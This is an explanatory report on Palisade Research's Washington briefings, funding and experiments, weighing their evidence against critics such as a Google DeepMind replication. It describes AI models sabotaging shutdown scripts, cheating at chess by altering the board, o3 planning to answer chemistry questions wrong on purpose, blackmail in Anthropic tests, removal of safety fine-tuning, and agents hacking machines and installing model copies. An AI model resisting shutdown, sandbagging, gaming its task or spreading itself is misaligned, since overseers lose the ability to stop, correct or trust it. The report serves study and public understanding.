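# Palisade Research's policymaker briefings and engagement in Washington

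## What is Palisade Research, and why does it brief policymakers?

Palisade Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how AI systems hack, deceive people and resist human control. It started work in 2023. Its staff run experiments on AI models, publish the results, explain them to the public in interviews and videos, and present them to lawmakers and officials in Washington. The Washington work consists largely of briefings, which are usually private meetings where outside experts inform lawmakers, their staff or officials. Unlike a hearing, a briefing leaves no public transcript.

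From its publications alone, Palisade looks like a small security laboratory. Its home page listed twenty items from October 2023 to February 2026, and only one, a comment on a proposed federal rule, was a policy document. Most of the others were technical reports on hacking or on models that misbehave. A few were demonstrations for a general audience. A demonstration is a working example of an AI system doing something, shown live, on video or in a published transcript. Ursula, from July 2024, takes a person's name, searches the web for recordings of them and trains a deepfake voice on the clips. FoxVox, released the same month, is a browser extension that uses GPT-4 to show how a website could push a hidden agenda or flatter a reader's biases.

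### From misuse to loss of control

The oldest entry on that list is Badllama, Palisade's project on Meta's Llama 2 models. Meta released these models in 2023 with open weights, which means that anyone could download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. Meta had given the chat version safety fine-tuning, extra training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Palisade undid that training in one of the models for less than $200. That budget buys little compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model. Rules on AI often use compute to determine which models they cover, because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

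Badllama was about people misusing AI, as was much of Palisade Research's early description of its work. In a hiring post written when it had three team members, the group listed "misuse risks from current systems" first, then asked how advances in hacking, deception and persuasion would affect the risk of catastrophe. By February 2026 it was describing its mission as helping people and institutions "avoid permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands or browsing, over many steps towards a goal. The danger in this later wording is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. The group's experiments shifted in the same direction, and since 2025 the best known have concerned shutdown resistance, in which a model interferes with a mechanism meant to turn it off.

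The change was mainly in which of the two concerns came first. Jeffrey Ladish, the executive director, was already talking about AI takeover in an April 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), and he presented the work on hacking and phishing as a way to get people to think about takeover.

An official who hears "loss of control" in a meeting could reasonably picture either of two outcomes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI testing group Apollo Research, distinguishes "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction.

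### The people

Ladish worked in information security before he ran Palisade. According to the organisation's biography of him, he helped build the security programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. SCAI's *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025), a short profile on a Singapore government site, adds that he did this through his own consultancy, Gordian, which suggests he was an outside contractor rather than a member of staff. Palisade also says he has helped advise the White House, the Department of Defense and congressional offices, but its description doesn't give dates or name the offices.

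Dave Kasten, Palisade's head of policy, works from Washington and is the only person on the team page whose biography lists them as based there. He was previously a management consultant at McKinsey and Booz Allen, where his clients were public agencies in defence, regulation and national security. He later worked with a British AI policy nonprofit on its recommendations.

Dmitrii Volkov, the head of research, left a doctorate at Purdue University to join Palisade. He had earlier worked on compilers at JetBrains and operating systems at Kaspersky. Petr Lebedev, the head of science communication, has a doctorate in physics education research and used to write and direct for the YouTube channel Veritasium. These titles were current in February 2026, when the team page listed eighteen people. Ladish was still speaking publicly about the group's concerns in June 2026, when Palisade's X feed carried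 his post about an Australian television feature on the AI race. A reporter had visited his office for the feature.

Jobs like Lebedev's are fairly new at Palisade. In the 2024 interview, Ladish said that the group had made no big media productions or long position papers, and that its work on future scenarios was "mostly" conversation. Palisade's first long video, which includes an interview with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, came out in February 2026.

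### The money

Palisade relies on philanthropy, notably from two funders concerned with AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $1,843,463 in May 2025, following earlier support in June 2024. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research* (2025) lists the purpose as general support, so Palisade can decide how to divide the money between experiments and its work in Washington.

The other is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Palisade's team page associates with the investor Jaan Tallinn. It offered to match donations one for one up to $1,133,000. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) introduced such pledges that year as commitments by a round's funder to match outside donations. Eli Tyre, Palisade's head of strategy, also supports grantmaking at the fund, according to the same team page. This does not show that he had any part in the award to Palisade,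 but it is relevant to judging the group's independence.

The match mattered because Palisade Research was short of reserves. On its donation page, it reported that as of December 2025 it had enough money for about seven months at its current rate of spending, or until roughly July 2026. It said that meeting the target would help it operate through 2026 and hire two to four more research engineers and two or three people in science communication.

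On 17 March 2026, three months into the campaign, Ladish wrote that $900,000 of the matching offer was still unclaimed and would expire in 14 days. On 27 April he reported that donors had given more than $900,000 in those two weeks and that Palisade had met its target, though it was "a pretty close call". If the fund paid its share in full, the campaign raised about $2.27 million, somewhat more than the previous year's Open Philanthropy grant.

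### Why show a behaviour instead of describing it

Palisade builds demonstrations first, rather than writing policy papers as many groups in Washington do. Ladish told the AXRP host Daniel Filan that people who hear about AI risk through words like "superintelligence" get lost in abstract argument. Someone who has watched a system deceive a person, and has seen what it did well and badly, can reason from that example and ask what it would mean for the system to become ten times better. If the researchers run the same test on last year's model and this year's, the audience can also see how quickly the models are improving. Under this plan, the conversation turns to takeover scenarios, and to what a present-day system still lacks to carry one out, only after the demonstrations.

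Another reason to brief officials is that they may not know facts that are uncontroversial among AI researchers. Badllama was based on one such fact, that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training. Ladish had guessed that most policymakers didn't know this, but he was still surprised to be right. He paraphrased the typical reaction as "Wait, what? You can just remove the guardrails?" He added that some congressional staff were technically adept and already knew, but found the demonstration useful because they could show it to other people.

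Demonstrations can also give a rough preview of what later models might do. Engineers can get more out of a model than an ordinary user would by adding scaffolding, extra software that gives it tools and keeps it on track. Ladish's example was a system that hired people through Taskrabbit, a website for odd jobs. It got one worker to fill balloons and deliver them to an address, and another to buy greeting cards. The result was harmless and took a good deal of custom work, but he expected later models to manage such tasks with far less help. Filan asked whether Palisade had much to teach anyone who already used a chatbot regularly. "At some level, no," Ladish answered, but he pointed to combinations that a chatbot user would not encounter, such as a model connected to a cloned voice and a telephone line.

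His complaints about computer security in the same interview suggest why he distrusts the alternative. He had a researcher compile the publicly known targets that Chinese state hackers compromised in 2023. The list was two pages long, and he couldn't tell how much was missing. He said that on questions like that, most people can only read a report in which the think tank RAND interviewed experts, and believe it. A demonstration requires less trust because the audience can see the thing itself.

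In a March 2025 talk, *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, Volkov (2025) explained that Palisade independently records every exchange with a language model, stores all the data, and generates its charts and publications automatically from that store. Others can then trace a claim back to the run that produced it. His example was a study of models that cheat at chess. The aim was to produce results that survive scrutiny when the findings are controversial and the audience includes policymakers.

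Even with good records, the main limitation is that most demonstrations show that a behaviour can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. The instructions given to the system also matter as much as the outcome. Ladish recalled the alarm over a test by the evaluation group METR in which GPT-4 told a Taskrabbit worker that it was a vision-impaired person to get help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. He noted that the testers had told the system to solve the task but had not told it to lie. A viewer who sees the lie without knowing about that instruction ends up with a worse understanding than before.

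The plan also has a tension that Ladish half acknowledged. He said that people are "really anchored on the current capabilities", while the decisions he cares about concern future systems. A demonstration can only show a current system, so the briefer also needs a forecast, and with it some of the abstract argument that the demonstration was supposed to spare the audience. Ladish's evidence in 2024 that showing works better than telling was the surprise of people he and his friends had shown things to. Their surprise is a fair sign that they learned something, but weak evidence that they judged the risk better afterwards. He offered no comparison with officials who had read a good memo instead.

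### Briefings, testimony, comments and lobbying

Outside experts have several ways of reaching the US government, which differ mainly in the public record they leave. Witnesses testify at hearings, usually at a committee's invitation, and the public can watch the exchange or read it later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* reproduces an account of one such exchange, at a House hearing on competition with China. Representative Neal Dunn of Florida asked Jack Clark, head of policy at Anthropic, about a test in which Claude had attempted blackmail. Clark said that safety testing might reduce such risks, and Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". If they had had the same conversation privately in Dunn's office, the public would know about it only if one of them chose to disclose it.

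A public comment is a written submission on a rule that an agency has proposed, and agencies normally publish the comments they receive. Palisade sent its October 2024 comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. The bureau had proposed reporting requirements for developers of dual-use foundation models, the government's 2023 term for broadly capable AI models that could pose serious security risks.

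A briefing may or may not legally count as lobbying. Palisade is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts it from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, such a charity may not support or oppose any candidate for office, and lobbying may not make up a "substantial part" of its activities. The code sets no figure for "substantial", but most public charities can choose a test based on spending instead. Under that test, they may spend on lobbying up to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of their annual charitable spending, plus 15, 10 and 5 per cent of successive portions above that, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $3 million a year could spend $300,000 of it on lobbying.

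Under that test, direct lobbying means a communication to a legislator, or to an official who helps shape legislation, that refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A researcher who shows a Senate aide a video of a model disabling its own off switch is therefore not lobbying. Urging a vote for a particular bill generally is lobbying. There are exceptions for balanced research that the charity also shares widely and for technical advice that a committee requests in writing. Comments on agency rules do not count as lobbying, because a rule is not legislation.

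The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which governs who must register as a lobbyist, defines lobbying differently. It also covers private contacts with senior executive-branch officials about rules and policies, but exempts testimony and comments on the public record. An organisation with its own staff lobbyists must register only if its lobbying costs exceed a quarterly threshold and at least one employee makes repeated lobbying contacts and spends a fifth or more of their working time on lobbying. A group can therefore lawfully brief Congress on a regular basis without registering.

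## What is publicly known about the Washington briefings?

Most of what outsiders know about Palisade's private briefings comes from Palisade itself. Its most specific account is a short paragraph on its donation page from December 2025. Palisade Research (2025) wrote there that it had built relationships in Washington and briefed executive branch officials and members of the House and Senate. It named two pieces of evidence it had shown to policymakers. It also wrote that its research had "been cited repeatedly by members of Congress and in congressional hearings".

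The paragraph was part of a fundraising appeal, so Palisade had reason to present its access in the best light. The central claim is still plausible, because the group employs a head of policy in Washington and congressional offices often meet outside experts. By "members" Palisade presumably meant elected representatives and senators, who are harder to reach than their staff. But it gave no names, dates, committees or agencies, and "officials in the executive branch" could mean anyone from a junior analyst to a senior White House adviser.

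Ladish's biography adds little to what is publicly known about the briefings. Palisade Research mentions his advice to government in a summary of his whole career, so some of that work may predate the organisation.

### What Palisade showed officials

Both exhibits Palisade singled out came from other groups. METR, an evaluation organisation, gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. For each model, it estimates the length of task the model completes half the time. When METR first published the trend in March 2025, that length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

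The chart suits a briefing because it measures progress in units anyone understands, but it is easy to read too much into it. A model with a two-hour score fails about half of the two-hour tasks in METR's set, and those tasks are closer to a programmer's work than to a nurse's or a diplomat's.

The other exhibit is a collection of model reasoning that Apollo Research published in September 2025 after testing OpenAI's models. A model writes this reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI normally hides it from users. In one test, OpenAI's o3 read that it might not be released if it did too well on chemistry questions, and wrote that it should get some wrong on purpose. Apollo had designed the test to give the model an incentive to do this, so the excerpt is an existence proof, meaning it shows only that the behaviour can occur.

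The chart shows officials that models are taking on longer tasks, and the transcript shows them that a model may work against the people testing it. Neither point depends on an experiment by Palisade. Its briefers were at least partly presenting other people's research, which makes it harder to attribute what officials learned to Palisade's own findings.

It is less clear how Palisade presented the material. Palisade wrote that it had "introduced" policymakers to this evidence, which could mean showing them a slide, a printout or a live demonstration on a laptop. In 2024, Ladish recalled congressional staff finding the Badllama demonstration useful, which suggests that some of them had seen it in some form. Neither account describes an official being shown a working system in a government office, and there appears to be no published account that does.

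Palisade does not appear to have taken part in a February 2025 exhibition of interactive demonstrations in the Rayburn House Office Building, though it would have been an obvious occasion to engage policymakers. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held the event, where Representative Bill Foster of Illinois and congressional staff tried tools that designed new viruses, faked audio recordings and misrepresented drone deployments. The center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* describes the exhibitors as research groups from 14 universities, which doesn't fit Palisade. The fake audio resembles Palisade's voice-cloning project, Ursula, but nothing else connects Palisade to the event.

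### Citations in Congress

Palisade named no hearing, member or date to support its claim about citations. With those details, the claim should be the easiest part of its account to check, because hearings are public. Its wording also covers members' remarks outside hearings, in speeches, letters or online posts. Until someone identifies the remarks, nobody can tell whether the speakers described the experiments correctly.

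Talk of loss of control in Congress is not enough to identify who Palisade briefed. The House hearing at which Neal Dunn questioned Anthropic's Jack Clark was on 25 June 2025, about a month after Palisade's shutdown results first drew wide attention. The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records several warnings where a reference to those results would have fit. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip that he introduced as coming from *The Matrix*, in which humans fight an AI army that has escaped their control, and then promised a bill requiring advanced AI to be safe before release. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a witness, said that Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners feared people might lose control of very advanced systems, and he asked Congress to set up a classified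 testing programme to measure that risk.

Neither man credited Palisade in those remarks. In Mowshowitz's account of the questioning that followed, Dunn raised two experiments on model misbehaviour with Clark. One was Anthropic's blackmail test, and the other was a study of "sleeper agents", models that could behave normally for months before turning harmful.

At least one document written for briefings in Washington cites Palisade's work specifically enough to check, and it contains a serious error. In *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, the advocate Alon Torres published papers prepared for meetings with congressional offices, including a four-page leave-behind handout and a one-page personal crib sheet. Torres does not appear on Palisade's team page. The handout, *AI Safety Briefing*, credits Palisade with showing that OpenAI's most capable model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79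 of 100 tests, "even when explicitly told to allow shutdown".

Palisade's original figures for o3, from May 2025, were 79 of 100 runs without that instruction and 7 of 100 with it. Torres gave the 79 as the result with the instruction, which makes outright disobedience look about eleven times as common as Palisade found. The description of the model was also out of date, since the handout cites a document from April 2026, and OpenAI had long since released more capable models than o3 by then.

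Torres made the mistake, but it shows how a result can change as advocates pass it to one another. A member who read out the figure from such a handout would misinform the committee while citing Palisade. Even an accurate citation would not show how the member had heard of the work. *The Wall Street Journal*, Fox News, BBC Newshour and *MIT Technology Review* all covered Palisade's 2025 research, so a congressional office could have learned of it without meeting the group.

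### The 65 test sessions

Palisade has disclosed far more about its rehearsals than about the briefings themselves. In 2025 its staff ran about 65 test sessions, explaining their understanding of the AI situation to small groups of paid participants. Some were local people, mostly college students, who came to the office. Others came through survey websites and joined by video call. Staff encouraged them to interrupt with questions and objections, then revised the material and tried it on a new group.

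Most sessions were loosely structured conversations around a few points or a metaphor. The later ones were often closer to presentations, with wording that staff had largely settled sentence by sentence. By about the fifteenth session, staff had a good idea of which points a listener needed to understand before others would make sense. After that, following the planned order usually cleared up confusion faster than departing from it. Staff let participants set the agenda in only about three sessions, with groups that had seemed especially interested.

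The clearest change was to a demonstration of how models reason. Staff first had participants watch a model solve a graduate-level mathematics problem, but they couldn't follow the problem or the reasoning and dismissed it as a computer being good at computer things. Palisade switched to a simple cipher. Participants spend a minute or two thinking about how to crack it, or ten minutes trying, and then watch the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 test one hypothesis after another until it finds the answer, usually much faster than they did. People had often insisted that models couldn't be creative or really think. According to staff, that objection stopped coming up after the cipher demonstration, although some participants were unimpressed by it.

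Whether participants drop an objection is a weak measure of their understanding. Palisade's staff suspected that many would still say AI can't be creative but no longer found the point relevant. They reported no before-and-after survey and no comparison with people who had heard a different explanation. Students and paid survey-takers also differ from congressional staff, who hear pitches every day and may be wary of a polished one. Palisade called some of the sessions "test briefings", but their main purpose was to help it make videos and similar material for the public. It is unclear how much of the script Palisade used in Washington.

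The sessions also help explain which evidence Palisade chooses to present. Its staff look for evidence that changes how non-experts understand what AI is, and have cited Apollo's transcripts and Palisade's own shutdown experiments as good examples. Some people in the AI safety community consider this advocacy. One critic argued that Palisade selects information partly to move listeners towards the conclusions it favours.

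Palisade argues in its defence that having expectations does not make research dishonest. A group that expects cigarettes to cause cancer can still run good studies, provided it reports negative results and doesn't overstate the positive ones. Palisade also publishes the transcripts and code from its shutdown and chess experiments so that others can check them. This is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but it works less well for the briefings, because no outsider can check which results an official saw or what the briefer left out.

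### How other groups' briefings compare

Other groups have documented similar work more fully. In 2025, ControlAI, a British campaign group, published an account of briefing more than 70 UK parliamentarians. Palisade's account gives no sense of the scale of its briefings.

CivAI, an American nonprofit that also demonstrates AI dangers, has more publicly identified audiences than Palisade. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* lists staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a multistate group of state lawmakers studying AI regulation, and law enforcement officials from the Washington area. CivAI's founders also testified publicly before a Texas House committee on AI.

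Public reactions from officials are even rarer, but one exists for an April 2026 demonstration in the House of models without their usual safeguards. According to a report carried by the House Homeland Security Committee, its chair, Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, told reporters that he had tested one model by asking for help kidnapping a lawmaker. He said it replied in less than three seconds with ways to find the target and the best places to act. The demonstration showed, much as Badllama did, that a model's safeguards can be removed, but this time a named official publicly described what he had seen and his reaction to it. Palisade has pointed to no comparable statement from anyone it briefed.

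News reports can also make private briefings public. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) revealed that the two companies had briefed the same committee's staff on their new models' implications for cybersecurity. Anthropic was then withholding its Mythos Preview model from public release because of how quickly it could find and exploit security flaws. Palisade's early work was about hacking, and by 2026 congressional staff could learn about the subject directly from the companies building the models. Palisade said in December 2025 that it would continue to brief policymakers, but it has not published a count of its meetings since then.

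### What Palisade has not published

Palisade also has not given a total for earlier years, or said when the briefings took place, whom it met, or how many of those people were members of Congress rather than staff. Unlike Torres, it has not released its slides or handouts, and it has reported no vote, question or decision that followed from a meeting. Confidentiality may explain part of this, since a congressional aide may ask franker questions in private and a group that named its contacts might lose them. But Palisade could give a total without naming anyone, and it could list the hearings in which it believes people cited its work, because those are already public.

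Even a complete list of meetings would show only that Palisade had access. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, includes an estimate that the average staffer may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is roughly right, one half-hour briefing could take all of that time. The briefing might then supply most of what the staffer knows about AI, or it might be forgotten amid the office's other work. The essay also points out that most AI governance research is several steps away from a policy that an interested lawmaker could put into effect, so a briefing could convince an official and still leave them with nothing concrete to do.

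The effect of the briefings is even harder to judge because offices that agree to hear about loss of control are probably more interested in it than those that decline. A member who raises the subject later might have done so without a briefing.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, addresses a problem close to the one Palisade studies in its shutdown research. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed an incident involving two of its own models. Nathaniel Moran, who sponsored the bill with Lieu, had already asked about AI systems that conduct their own research at the June 2025 hearing. Palisade may have briefed one or both sponsors, but it has not said so, and the OpenAI incident gave them a reason to act either way.

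## What do Palisade's demonstrations show, and how strong is the evidence?

Palisade's first demonstrations for a general audience showed what someone with bad intentions could do with AI. Palisade built Ursula, its voice-cloning tool, on a hunch that an AI system could do most of a scammer's work on its own. It introduced the tool in July 2024 by citing two real cases: a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay home, and a video call in which a deepfake executive cost a Hong Kong company $25 million. FoxVox, a browser extension, let people watch it slant the text of the web page in front of them. Both tools made a danger easy to picture, but neither measured how many people the fakes or the slanted pages would fool.

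Both tools concern misuse, as does Badllama, in which Palisade cheaply removed an open-weight model's safety fine-tuning. Evidence for loss of control must instead show a model doing something that its users didn't want and that nobody asked for. Palisade's best-known attempts to find such behaviour began with chess.

### Cheating at chess

In a February 2025 study, Palisade told AI models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. The models could tamper with the software around the game. According to Palisade, OpenAI's o1-preview and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often cheated by default. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. Some models altered the position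 on the board, and some tried to disable the opponent.

Palisade had expected something like this because developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the right result. Palisade hypothesized that such training would make models push past obstacles even where people would rather they stopped. *Help keep AI under human control*, its December 2025 fundraising post, reports that a later run with OpenAI's o3 produced a larger effect.

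The contrast between the two groups of models is stronger evidence than any single game, since all of them faced the same task. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. The models were also told to win and had no realistic chance of beating Stockfish honestly, so a model that took the instruction literally had a reason to cheat.

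### Resisting shutdown

The shutdown experiment took the same idea further by making the task conflict with a direct sign that people wanted the model to stop. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script that shut the model down, so a model that carried on as normal would lose the chance to finish. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway.

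When given no instruction about how to treat the shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted it in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When Palisade added a sentence telling the models to comply, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the researchers told it that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

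*Existential Indifference* (2026), a paper on how language models write about their own ending, reports that the study ran more than 100,000 trials and found resistance of up to 97 per cent under explicit instructions not to interfere. That is hard to reconcile with the 72 per cent above unless the wording or placement of the instruction differed. Palisade's staff have reported that resistance rose when they moved the instruction from the user's message to the developer's prompt, which a company gives a model before any user types. This is odd, because developers generally train models to give that prompt more weight than a user's message. A single percentage from this study is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model it describes, what the model had been told and where the instruction appeared.

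In February 2026 Palisade repeated the demonstration with a language model controlling a physical robot. Palisade reported that explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance rarer in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. The robot makes the demonstration more compelling on video. It also adds evidence from a second setting, though the model faces much the same conflict as in the original work.

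### Were the instructions simply unclear?

The main objection came from Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) at Google DeepMind. In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they rebuilt the maths environment from transcripts that Palisade had released and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times per condition. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting any response other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around first or tried to hand in its answers early.

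On that measure, Gemini complied 7 per cent of the time in the original setting and 84 per cent of the time when told in advance that a shutdown might come and that it must allow it. The researchers then read the model's written reasoning in the remaining cases. The reasoning repeatedly described a conflict between finishing the user's problems and allowing the shutdown, with no instruction about which mattered more. Compliance rose to 100 per cent when the researchers told the model that the shutdown took precedence and explained how to comply. They added the explanation because the model had sometimes interpreted shutting down as requiring it to stop issuing commands altogether, and had done so.

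They also tried to provoke any survival instinct by telling Gemini that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. Compliance stayed at 100 per cent, and o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini also complied every time, over 500 runs each. As a control, the researchers went back to the unclarified instructions but sent the shutdown request only after the model had submitted its answers. With nothing left to finish, all three models complied every time.

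This careful work makes a survival drive a poor explanation of what Palisade saw. A thousand clean runs make a true rate above about 0.3 per cent unlikely in that setting, though they don't prove that it is zero. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they allowed for a mild preference for staying on that the environment is too noisy to detect. They classed the behaviour as an accident risk, in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

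Rajamanoharan and Nanda's tests did not include Grok 4, the only model that kept resisting at a high rate after Palisade clearly told it to comply. In Palisade's own follow-up tests, published in the meantime, clearer wording reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own environment, they found it less effective than their own wording, which they took as further evidence of how sensitive models are to phrasing. Palisade's staff point out that this sensitivity does not explain some results, such as the rise in resistance when the same instruction moved to the developer's prompt. They also tested the suggestion that the maths was so easy that the models mistook the shutdown for the real puzzle, but harder competition problems made almost no difference.

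The two sides hardly disagree about motive, though. Palisade's staff say they never attributed the behaviour to a general will to survive, and that they and Nanda both put it down largely to something like a drive to finish the task. A casual reader of Palisade's posts on X could easily have missed this distinction. The posts linked the result to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which predicted that AI systems would develop a drive to prevent their own shutdown. The posts did add that the systems would do so in order to achieve their goals.

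### Does it matter that the motive was the task?

Readers of the DeepMind post argued about this at length, and their argument matters more for policy. One argued that the drive to finish the task is exactly the motive to worry about. According to instrumental convergence, the theory behind much of the concern about AI takeover, some steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. On this view, a system that doesn't value survival for its own sake could still resist shutdown, simply because it has a task and can see that it can't do the task while off. A developer can forbid each unwanted step in the prompt once someone has thought of it, but nobody can list them all.

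One of the post's authors replied that a model which takes its goals from its instructions is much easier to control than one which keeps its own goal across settings. If a model reliably obeys a plain sentence such as "shutdown comes first", people can set the limits they want in ordinary language. The same author conceded that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would probably not have been enough here, because the model couldn't tell what the user intended. The instruction that worked mentioned shutdown explicitly, so somebody had to foresee the conflict. That is easy in a maths quiz and much harder when an agent works for a day in a company's systems.

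Another reader pointed to Anthropic's blackmail experiments, which complicate the purely task-based account. Most models still blackmailed an executive when the researchers had given them no explicit goal and the only threat was replacement. Anthropic could not say how much self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up each contributed.

Suspicion is a problem for Palisade's test too. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that in 89 per cent of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it considered in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. One of them compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and a player naturally assumes the announcement is part of the puzzle. If the models treated the message this way, both their resistance and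 their perfect compliance after the wording changed are weak evidence of what they would do in a real shutdown.

### Hacking and self-copying

Palisade's cybersecurity tests are easier to interpret because they measure a model's abilities rather than its motives. In November 2025 Palisade reported that GPT-5 had finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93 per cent of the human competitors and one place behind the team ranked third in the world. Competition puzzles have known solutions and no active defenders, so the ranking measures skill but is only a rough guide to the damage a model could do.

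The newest result comes from Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (May 2026), in which agents broke into vulnerable computers on a test network and set up working copies of a model there. A copy could then attack the next machine. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight Chinese model, succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts, depending on the weakness it had to exploit. A smaller, newer Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each reached 33 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent.

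The 81 per cent figure is for Opus installing copies of Qwen, not of itself. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported that AI models can "copy themselves", which was true of the Qwen runs but not of those with Claude or GPT. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a closed model could escape from the company that runs it. It is more relevant to open-weight models, which a criminal or a hostile state could set loose on purpose.

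As Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* notes, the researchers had instructed the agents to find weaknesses and copy themselves, so the experiment shows that they can do this but not whether a model would try it unprompted. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test machines to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might look far less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks.

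In December 2025, Palisade Research wrote that a meaningful test would require a model to obtain computing power, or the money to rent it, despite anti-bot defences and competition for resources. The May study that followed tested only the break-in and the copying, on machines the researchers had left open to attack. It is still a real step towards that test, and the success rates are high enough that the remaining steps deserve checking soon.

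### Is this research or advocacy?

Palisade Research chose to study self-replication partly with Washington in mind. It described self-replication as a risk that policymakers "find concrete and legible" and said that officials had shown significant interest. Choices like this have led to the charge that its research is advocacy with predictable results. A pseudonymous critic, 1a3orn, wrote the charge as a short mock computer program: think of an experiment, keep altering it until it looks scary, then publish. The critic acknowledged that someone following this process could report each result with scrupulous honesty, but said the overall picture could still be lopsided.

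A staff member who helps choose Palisade's experiments said this was close but different in an important way. According to the staff member, Palisade looks for behaviour that current models can show, that matters to some step in its account of an AI takeover, and that will be striking to non-experts without seeming misleading once they learn the details. The critic went through the website and replied that nearly everything from before 2025 was about misuse and had little to do with takeover, so frightening stories looked like the common thread. The staff member agreed that this was about right, and said Palisade had started out making "scary demos" and hacking tests and was moving away from the scary demos.

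In the same exchange, the staff member recalled that the idea for the shutdown work came from an internal memo requesting demonstrations of instrumental convergence, because briefers found that audiences couldn't take thought experiments about AI motives seriously. Palisade was therefore looking for evidence of a conclusion it already held. Yet the staff member also wrote that the shutdown result doesn't really demonstrate instrumental convergence, and that Palisade published it because it was interesting and surprising. The staff member added that most of the research would not change Palisade's own views if it came out the other way. For example, a failed attempt at self-replication in 2026 would only have meant that the ability would arrive later.

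That last admission matters more than the search for striking examples. If a study's failure would barely change the researchers' minds, the study illustrates their theory but can't do much to test it. It can still be accurate, and outsiders can check the chess and shutdown work against the published transcripts, as the DeepMind team did. Palisade's staff also say the models surprised them. They expected a model to rewrite the chess board if it had no other way to win, but could not predict which models would. They also did not foresee that some would try to replace their opponent or get moves from their own copy of Stockfish.

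Palisade has also published at least one partly reassuring result. In a project with RAND on whether people could turn language models into biology lab assistants, Palisade found that extra pre-training on biology texts was unlikely to help much, although more targeted training probably would.

Outsiders can't see how many set-ups researchers tried before finding the ones they published. If researchers try two hundred and publish only the one that misbehaves, the transcripts will be genuine but misleading. Palisade disclosed that its Misalignment Bounty, which paid the public for examples of agents pursuing unintended goals, drew 295 submissions and rewarded nine. For the shutdown result, staff say they found the behaviour on about the second thing they tried, and they accept that readers have no way of knowing this. Palisade could publish a count of the set-ups it tried and dropped, which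 would answer the critic better than any statement of intent.

### What a lawmaker can take from it

The fundraising post names one member of Congress who cited Palisade's work, Representative Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican. He told a House hearing that Palisade had found that AI had "chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote the code. This is half right for the shutdown experiment. The models did override a signal to stop, but the goal they furthered was to finish maths problems that the researchers had given them.

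Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will, but rejects the inference that models would resist when their actions would cause a catastrophe. The maths task was a single task with nothing harmful at stake, clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the models DeepMind tested, and most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4 alone. The Grok 4 point is less reassuring than it sounds, because three of the most capable models resisted about nine times in ten when no one had told them how to treat the shutdown, and people who deploy agents will often forget to tell them.

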